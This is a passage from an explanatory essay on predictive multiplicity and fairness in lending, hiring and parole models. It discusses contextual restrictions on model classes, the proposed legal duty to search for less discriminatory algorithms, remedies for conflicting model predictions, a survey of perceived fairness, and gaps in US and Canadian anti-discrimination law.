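A restriction can remove the models that treat groups most equally. The lender in the earlier example has 100 customers in each of three income groups, and 49 of the low-income customers, 30 of the middle-income ones and 80 of the high-income ones repaid. If women make up 80 of the low-income customers, 50 of the middle-income ones and 20 of the high-income ones, the lender's two good models compare as follows.

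| Groups approved | Errors among 300 people | Women approved | Men approved | Obeys the income rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99 | 20 of 150 | 80 of 150 | yes |
| Low and high | 101 | 100 of 150 | 100 of 150 | no |

The income rule removes the disagreement by excluding the second model, but it leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates. The excluded model would have eliminated this gap while making two more errors. The most accurate model that satisfies the rule and has no gap approves everyone and makes 141 errors.

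Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how far a developer could reduce such gaps without any limit on the model class. They start with the most accurate model they can estimate and calculate how many expected errors reversing each decision would add. If p is a person's chance of a good outcome, this number is |2p − 1|. A developer who accepts a 0.5 percentage point loss of accuracy on 1,000 applicants can add five expected errors, enough to reverse 50 decisions that add 0.1 each. To close a gap in approval rates, the method reverses the refusals in one group and the approvals in the other that add the fewest expected errors. This amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group.

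A tolerance of less than half a percentage point eliminated the gap on German Credit and a set of health records, while Adult required slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the same Rashomon sets usually had much larger gaps, so a developer who selects only for accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest one by chance. Limiting the class did not always make a random search worse. On the health records, sampling linear models reduced the gap more than sampling from all possible sets of decisions, although the deliberate search reduced it more than either.

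The search affects some groups more than others. On German Credit, the model that eliminated the gap reversed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% for an average model in the same Rashomon set. Women are the smaller group in these data, so each reversal changes their approval rate more. Dai and colleagues treat the difference in reversal rates as unequal exposure to arbitrary decisions, but the method reverses decisions only in the direction that closes the gap. If women start with the lower approval rate, the affected women gain approvals and the affected men lose them, so it is the men who could object that an equally good model would have approved them.

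### The proposed duty to search

Under US law, a lender, employer or landlord can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The firm can defend the practice as a business necessity, but the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that model multiplicity weakens this defence. If equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups almost always exist, the accuracy of the firm's model doesn't show that its gap is necessary. The paper therefore proposes that firms should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before deploying one, and that courts should expect evidence of a reasonable search as part of the firm's defence.

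*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) would place this burden on firms because they have more resources and are better able to search than applicants, who usually have neither the data nor the computing power. Black, Koepke and colleagues add that developers make many choices that narrow the range of models they explore, and each can exclude a fairer model without anyone noticing. A contextual restriction is one such choice. On their argument, a bank couldn't defend an approval gap just by showing that its model was the most accurate one that obeyed the income rule, but would also have to justify the rule itself.

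No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote, and they limit the proposal to employment, housing and credit. Enforcement has since become less certain. Dai and colleagues note that Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, but they argue that the statutes haven't changed and firms can still be liable.

A search may also achieve less than the proposal suggests. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue that Rashomon sets have fallen short of their promise partly because structural biases make every equally good model rate certain qualified people as risky. Choosing another model from the set can't help those people. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model is adequate, so courts would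 have to judge what is reasonable. They also find that mathematical and computational obstacles only weakly limit the search.

### Searching within a restricted class

A bank can combine a contextual restriction with a search for fairer models if the restricted class still contains some. Singh and Castillo did this in the prison study. However, they didn't run an unconstrained search for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the monotonicity constraints excluded fairer models.

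Some restrictions fit particular search methods better than others. Monotonicity is compatible with the separate group thresholds that Dai and colleagues use, because if a score never falls as income rises, a higher income can't turn an approval into a refusal under any of them. Excluding sex from the decision rules out separate thresholds for women and men, since a woman and a man with the same score could then get different decisions. Legal scholars disagree about how far firms may use protected attributes to set thresholds.

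A bank that excludes sex as a feature can still use it to compare trained models. Dai and colleagues estimate that on German Credit, with a tolerance of two percentage points, choosing the fairest of 40 randomly drawn models would reduce the approval gap by 46%. The bank should check the chosen model on fresh records, since Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that a small gap on one test set may be due to luck.

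Before relying on a restriction, the bank could run the search with and without it. If the two searches find similar gaps, the restriction has done the groups little harm. If the unrestricted search finds a much fairer model of about the same accuracy, as in the lender example, the bank's reason for the restriction matters. In that example, it couldn't defend the income rule as a fact about repayment, because its low-income customers repaid more often than its middle-income ones. It could still argue that no one should be refused for earning more, but it would have to explain why this principle justifies a gap of 40 percentage points.

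*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers firms a rule for when to stop searching. As a firm retrains its model, the method calculates an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how much further retraining could reduce the gap. The firm could show this limit to a court as evidence of good faith. But the limit applies only to the training procedure the firm repeats. A bank that retrains only models that obey its income rule could demonstrate that it had searched those models thoroughly and still have missed a fairer model that breaks the rule.

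## Who chooses the restriction, and whether the resulting consistency is fair

Even if a bank searches thoroughly among the models that obey its income rule, it may still have to explain why it chose that rule. Its customers might object that choosing the rule was as arbitrary as choosing a model, or that the remaining models all give the same wrong answer. They might also suspect the bank of narrowing the model class to block complaints, or ask why it didn't use a remedy that keeps the class unchanged.

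### Two defensible sets of rules

Suppose a lender has records of 400 past customers, 100 in each of four groups, and knows only their income, the length of their credit history and whether they repaid. It considers two sets of rules for its model. Under the first, neither a higher income nor a longer history may count against anyone. The second keeps the income rule but excludes credit history, because a short history often means the applicant is young. The lender treats models as equally good if they make at most three more errors than the best model in the class.

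| Income | Credit history | Number who repaid | Best model using history | Best model ignoring history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | long | 90 | approve | approve |
| high | short | 48 | refuse | approve |
| low | long | 52 | approve | refuse |
| low | short | 20 | refuse | refuse |

The model that uses credit history makes 126 errors, and the one that ignores it makes 134. Each is the only good model in its class, so no applicant can point to an equally good model in the same class that would treat them differently. But the two models disagree about 200 of the 400 people. An applicant with a high income and a short history gets a loan only if the lender chose the class that ignores credit history.

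The lender also has to choose what to predict. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that even "default" has no fixed meaning, because a creditor must decide how many months of missed payments count. On data from a healthcare programme, they found that the choice of what to predict could create more multiplicity than the choice among nearly optimal models of a single outcome. A bank that carefully justifies its income rule but not its definition of default may therefore have failed to address the larger source of multiplicity.

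A defender of restrictions can reply that a rule, unlike a random seed, gives the refused applicant a reason she can examine and contest. Her outcome still depends on the bank's choice, but she can dispute whether a short history makes default more likely, or whether the bank should hold it against the young.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue, more radically, that an arbitrary decision by a single lender or employer doesn't in itself wrong anyone. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they use it to describe a decision made with a tool that serves its owner's aims badly. A lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently, so using a poor tool doesn't wrong the people it misjudges. An applicant can still have a valid complaint on other grounds, for example if the lender discriminated by race or ignored announced criteria that she had relied on.

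If they are right, the lender in the example may choose either set of rules. But publishing the rules would strengthen the applicant's position, because she could then object if the lender departed from them. The argument is less convincing for a parole board, which must apply legal criteria and answer to the public for how it applies them.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A model that rejects every applicant is perfectly consistent. It also satisfies the income rule, does not use marital status, and is not influenced by sex, directly or indirectly. None of these restrictions would exclude it, so only an accuracy requirement can rule it out.

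Agreement among reasonably accurate models doesn't show that they are right. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) edited the predictions of 25 good models so that they would agree more. On four data sets, the rate at which pairs of models gave a person clearly different scores fell by 91% to 99.8%, but on three of the four, the accuracy of the models' average prediction changed by less than 1%.

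A false rule can harm the same people every time. If low-income customers usually repay but the income rule leads a bank to refuse them all, retraining the model with new random seeds won't help them. Without the rule, some of the bank's good models might have approved them.

Creel and Hellman think the moral position changes when so many lenders make the same mistake that the applicant cannot borrow elsewhere. An exclusion this broad needs a justification, and an arbitrary tool has none. Even if a tool serves its owners' aims, that may not be a strong enough justification.

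Suppose a third of all good models would approve an applicant who would repay. If five lenders each pick a good model independently, the chance that all five refuse her is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. If they all use the same model, it is 67%. Using different models also makes bad loans more likely. An applicant who would default, and whom a third of the models would approve, has an 87% chance of finding a lender if the five choose independently, compared with 33% if they share a model.

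This is in tension with cross-model fairness. If all lenders adopted the same narrow class and trained on similar records, cross-model fairness would mean that an applicant refused by one lender would be refused by all of them. Consistency is therefore easier to defend within one lender than across a market. A regulator could require a few well-founded rules, such as the one about income, and let lenders differ on the rest.

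The objection has less force against Sokol and colleagues' version of the proposal, since they compare only models that reach a required accuracy and plan to include actual outcomes in later measures of cross-model fairness. When a written rule is wrong, showing that it is false also identifies the cause of many bad decisions at once, whereas errors that vary with the seed have no such common cause. But a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so it may never discover that its rule is wrong unless it lends to some of them or obtains records from a lender that does.

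### Declaring a narrow class

Sokol and colleagues propose letting people challenge a decision by producing a rival model. If a bank refused someone a loan, the challenger would have to build a model from the bank's declared class that reaches the required accuracy and approves the loan. The bank would try to leave as few such models as possible. Sokol and colleagues expect this contest to improve the deployed model over time.

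Few applicants could do this alone. Sokol and colleagues suggest either collective action, in which volunteers pool evidence, or an oversight body with unrestricted access to everything it needs to search for rival models. For collective action, they cite Gender Shades, a project that exposed accuracy gaps in commercial gender-classification software.

Either way, challengers need a description of the model class and at least some of the training data, which may contain trade secrets. The bank can withhold the records it uses to measure accuracy and test submitted models on them itself, as organisers of machine-learning competitions do. This would also make it harder to tailor a rival model to those records. The bank could separately publish cases, without their outcomes, so that challengers can look for disagreement between models.

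The weakness is that the bank writes the description of the class. If it declares only boosted trees with one group of settings, trained on one set of features, a challenger can't submit anything else. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,779 job applicants that shows how a narrow description can hide disagreement between models. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether applications would succeed, keeping 20 good models in each comparison. Changing only the random seed revealed less disagreement than changing the features, training settings and seed together.

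Ganesh and colleagues therefore refuse to limit their definition of multiplicity to one model class or one data set. This makes sense from the applicant's point of view, since every choice in building the model may have affected her result. But a definition this wide does not account for the bank's good reasons for excluding a model. A model that penalises higher earnings would count as a legitimate alternative even if everyone agreed that the bank was right to reject it.

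A possible solution is to let challengers change anything for which the bank has not recorded a reason. They could then change the random seed, the split between training and test records, and most software settings, but not the income rule, so a bank could no longer defeat a complaint by declaring one seed. Challengers should also be able to dispute a rule directly, for example by showing that the reason for it is false or that an equally accurate model without it would treat a protected group much better.

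The bank must still decide what a successful challenger should get. If it approves only that person, it rewards those who have the time and help to bring a challenge. If it approves everyone in the disputable region, it ends up with the fair-by-design classifier and its usual loss of accuracy. Reviewing everyone in the affected part of the region by hand would avoid both problems, provided the region is small enough.

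### Remedies that leave the class alone

A bank can also deal with conflicting predictions after training its models. It can average them, send disputed cases to a person, reconcile the models by editing them until they agree, or draw lots. In the table, the accuracy figures for reconciling and drawing lots are relative to averaging and come from the four data sets that Haghighat and colleagues used.

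| Remedy | What the applicant gets | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A more stable score, which may still be close to the threshold | Often better than a typical single model | Hard if the models rely on different features |
| Abstaining | A human decision, usually after a delay | Depends on the reviewer | The reviewer can give reasons |
| Reconciling | Nearly the same score from every edited model | 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher | The bank can show which model erred more in the disputed cases |
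| Drawing lots | A chance of approval equal to the share of models that approve | 1.0% to 4.2% lower | The selected model supplies reasons, but chance selected the model |

Averaging the models' scores doesn't require a theory of lending, but two banks that average different small collections of models can still reach different decisions about an applicant near the threshold. Meyer and colleagues also warn that combining models can hide their disagreement, which makes the result harder to challenge. Person 4 would learn that her average score was too low, but not that some of the models would have approved her.

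Abstaining helps only if someone then reviews the case. Meyer and colleagues observe that researchers rarely explain what should happen after a model abstains, and that in practice doing nothing often leads to the bad outcome. For example, a loan applicant gets no money while the application is undecided. Review can also take a lot of work, since about 30% of prisoners in Catalonia received conflicting predictions.

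An audit can miss errors that the models agree on. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* tests a system that sends a case to an expert when the models' average prediction is close to the threshold or when small changes to the input alter their scores. In one experiment, language models judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. The share of errors that went unreviewed was about 40% with one model, about 25% with three, and about 15% with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models.

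The models' predictions were stable and high-confidence on the remaining errors, so checking for inconsistency could not reveal those errors. The experiment also assumes that the expert is always right. This may be reasonable for comparing sentences, but a loan officer can't know who will repay.

**Reconciling** changes the models themselves. The main method that Haghighat and colleagues propose works as follows:

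1. Find the two models whose scores differ most, on average, on records kept out of training.
2. Select the people to whom one of these models gives a clearly higher score than the other.
3. Check which model has the larger errors for those people.
4. Shift that model's scores for them by a single amount, towards both the actual outcomes and the average of the original models. Keep the change only if it reduces the error enough.
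5. Make the same shift for new people about whom the two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat until the models nearly agree or no further change helps.

This can give a refused applicant a better reason for the decision than averaging does. If the rival model that would have approved her made larger errors in similar cases where the models disagreed, the bank has a reason to prefer its own model. But the shift also moves scores towards the original average, and a bank that started with different models could reach a different consensus.

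Reconciling can also break a contextual rule. Suppose one model scores a low earner at 0.60 and an otherwise identical higher earner at 0.62, while another scores both at 0.56. Both models obey the income rule. If only gaps above 0.05 between the models count as disagreement, the method may lower the first model's score for the higher earner alone. Lowering it by 0.05 would put it at 0.57, below the low earner's 0.60. The bank would have to check and repair the edited models. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, and the bank could impose the income rule at that stage.

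Creel and Hellman favour **drawing lots** as the remedy in hiring and lending. Several lenders could share a collection of good models and select one at random for each decision, so that no applicant meets the same refusal everywhere. In the opening example, person 4 would have a two-thirds chance of approval. On average, this is exactly as accurate as picking one of the models at random and using it for everyone. The table shows an accuracy loss because averaging the models is more accurate than using a typical single model.

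Random selection spreads mistakes across people but does not reduce them. It suits lending much better than parole hearings, where one unlucky draw may keep someone in prison for months.

A bank can combine these remedies with restricting the class. None of the remedies ensures that the result satisfies the income rule unless the original models do, and restricting the class often leaves several good models with slightly different thresholds. The bank could first exclude models for reasons it can defend, then average those that remain and send the closest cases to a reviewer.

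### What people think is fair

Meyer and colleagues analysed online survey answers from 358 US adults. Each participant read about an AI system for one of eight tasks, including finding tumours, selecting people for tax audits and upgrading airline passengers. Participants rated the system's fairness, learned that an equally good model gave different results in some cases, and then rated the system's fairness again.

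The average rating did not change significantly. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the system would make good and fair decisions fell by about 0.12 points, while agreement that its use was appropriate rose by about 0.13. The researchers had explained the general idea of multiplicity before the first rating, so the second explanation may have told participants little that was new. The result therefore does not show that people are indifferent to multiplicity.

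Participants had much clearer views about what to do when models disagree. They chose the option they preferred from each pair. The approximate results below combine the reported rates with the reported differences between options.

| What to do when the models disagree | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | 60% |
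| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Follow the original model | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

Participants showed this preference for experts before they had seen these options. When asked to explain in their own words how to settle a disagreement, 244 of the 358 mentioned a human decision-maker. But the survey had described each AI system as good because it usually agreed with human experts, which made the experts' judgment the standard of correctness. Participants might have trusted experts less if they had read how often experts disagree with each other.

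The low score for random choice is a problem for Creel and Hellman's proposal but does not refute it, because the scenarios described one organisation's decision, while the strongest argument for drawing lots concerns people whom a whole sector might exclude.

Participants were also more willing to give people the benefit of the doubt when the decision offered a reward than when it imposed a punishment. This conflicts with Singh and Castillo's argument that doubt should count most in favour of someone facing punishment. However, the punishments in the survey were mild, such as job probation, a tax audit or a changed flight, and none of the eight tasks involved prison or a loan.

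The researchers did not ask about restricting the model class. Only 17 participants suggested a specific rule for settling disagreements, but the question was about two existing models, not about which models an organisation should consider. The survey therefore gives little indication of whether people would accept an income rule as the reason for a refusal.

### What to put on record

Since a restriction can decide who gets a loan, the bank should record enough about the restriction for an outsider to judge it. The record for the earlier example's rule, which excludes credit history, might look like this.

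| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule | The model may not use the length of an applicant's credit history |
| Its ground | Normative: the bank should not refuse people for being young, and a short history often reveals youth |
| Who the bank consulted | Loan officers, younger applicants, people with low incomes and long histories, and an independent reviewer |
| The evidence | How closely credit history follows age; errors on 400 past customers rise from 126 to 134 |
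| Whose outcome changes | 100 people with high incomes and short histories gain approval; 100 with low incomes and long histories lose it |

The last entry matters because the overall loss of accuracy hides it. The rule adds only eight errors in 400 cases but changes the decision for half of the customers. The bank should also count the rejected customers who lose a model that would have approved them. Even if a rule leaves the deployed model unchanged, it can exclude the only good model that would have approved a particular customer. Her rejection stands, but she can no longer challenge it by pointing to that model.

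Whom the bank should consult depends on its reason for the rule. If the reason is that credit history predicts repayment, the bank needs people who understand how the records were made. If the reason is that young people deserve equal access to credit, it should hear from those who would gain and lose from the rule. Meyer and colleagues recommend involving the people affected in the design for each task, because preferences in their survey varied with what was at stake. Consultation may not produce agreement, so the bank should also record serious objections and say why it rejected them.

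The bank should date the record and finish writing each rule and the reason for it before training. Otherwise it could calculate who benefits under each set of rules, choose the set it prefers, and justify it afterwards. If later evidence leads it to change a rule, it should keep the old version and explain the change.

The record should also give the share of people who still receive conflicting predictions, a figure Meyer and colleagues want developers to include in a model's documentation. With this figure, the accuracy standard and the choices left open, a challenger would know where to look for a rival model. The record would not prove that a rule is right, but an outsider could use it to find out who chose the rule and on what evidence.

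### Where the law is silent

Anti-discrimination law offers some protection against arbitrary predictions, but mainly when the harm is connected to a protected characteristic. Ganesh and colleagues examine how this would work in Canadian employment law. Provincial human rights codes cover most employers, and the Canadian Human Rights Act covers federally regulated ones such as banks. In both cases, a person who alleges discrimination has to satisfy a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Moore v. British Columbia* in 2012:

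1. The person has a characteristic that the law protects.
2. The person suffered an adverse impact.
3. The protected characteristic was a factor in that impact.

In one hypothetical case, an Ontario employer chooses between two hiring models with the same accuracy and group fairness. The models recommend the same majority-group candidates but differ on which ethnic minority candidates to recommend. A rejected minority candidate goes to court. The candidate clearly meets the first condition for discrimination, having a protected characteristic, so the hard question is whether the greater arbitrariness that minority candidates face counts as an adverse impact.

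Ganesh and colleagues argue that a hiring model disadvantages minority candidates if its decisions are less predictable for them than for the majority, even when both groups have the same average chance of a job. Candidates who can't predict how a model will judge them find it harder to decide where to apply or how to improve their chances. If the employer retrains the model, advice based on the old version may become useless. If a court accepted this argument and found that ethnicity was a factor, the employer could still try to justify the difference.

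The legal argument is compatible with Creel and Hellman's denial that applicants have a general right to predictable decisions, because it concerns only unequal unpredictability. It would matter to a developer who restricts the model class, because the restriction might remove most conflicting predictions for the majority but few for a minority. Overall consistency would then improve while the inequality between the groups grew. The developer should therefore record conflicting predictions separately for each group.

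It is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument. Ganesh and colleagues had no real cases to draw on when they wrote in 2024, and their example assumes that the employer tells the candidate about the other model, which a real candidate would rarely know existed. The hiring data in their study showed more conflicting predictions for women than for men, so a candidate who complained about ethnicity would need separate evidence.

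The anti-discrimination law that Ganesh and colleagues describe gives no remedy to someone whose rejection has nothing to do with a protected characteristic, even if every employer in a sector uses the same model and rejects the same person. They consider this deeply unfair. They leave the corresponding questions about credit to further research.

US credit law leaves a similar gap. Meyer and colleagues, drawing on Black and colleagues, note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to justify refusals, which may be harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. But as Black and colleagues read the law, a challenge to the choice of model depends on harm to a protected group, as does the proposed duty to search for less discriminatory models. Person 4 could therefore learn that her short credit history counted against her and still have no right to be judged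 by model B.

Ganesh and colleagues suggest that competition law could help where one model dominates a sector. Regulators might, for example, stop a developer from being the sole owner of its training data, so that smaller firms could build competing models. But if those firms all train on the same data, their models may still reject the same people.
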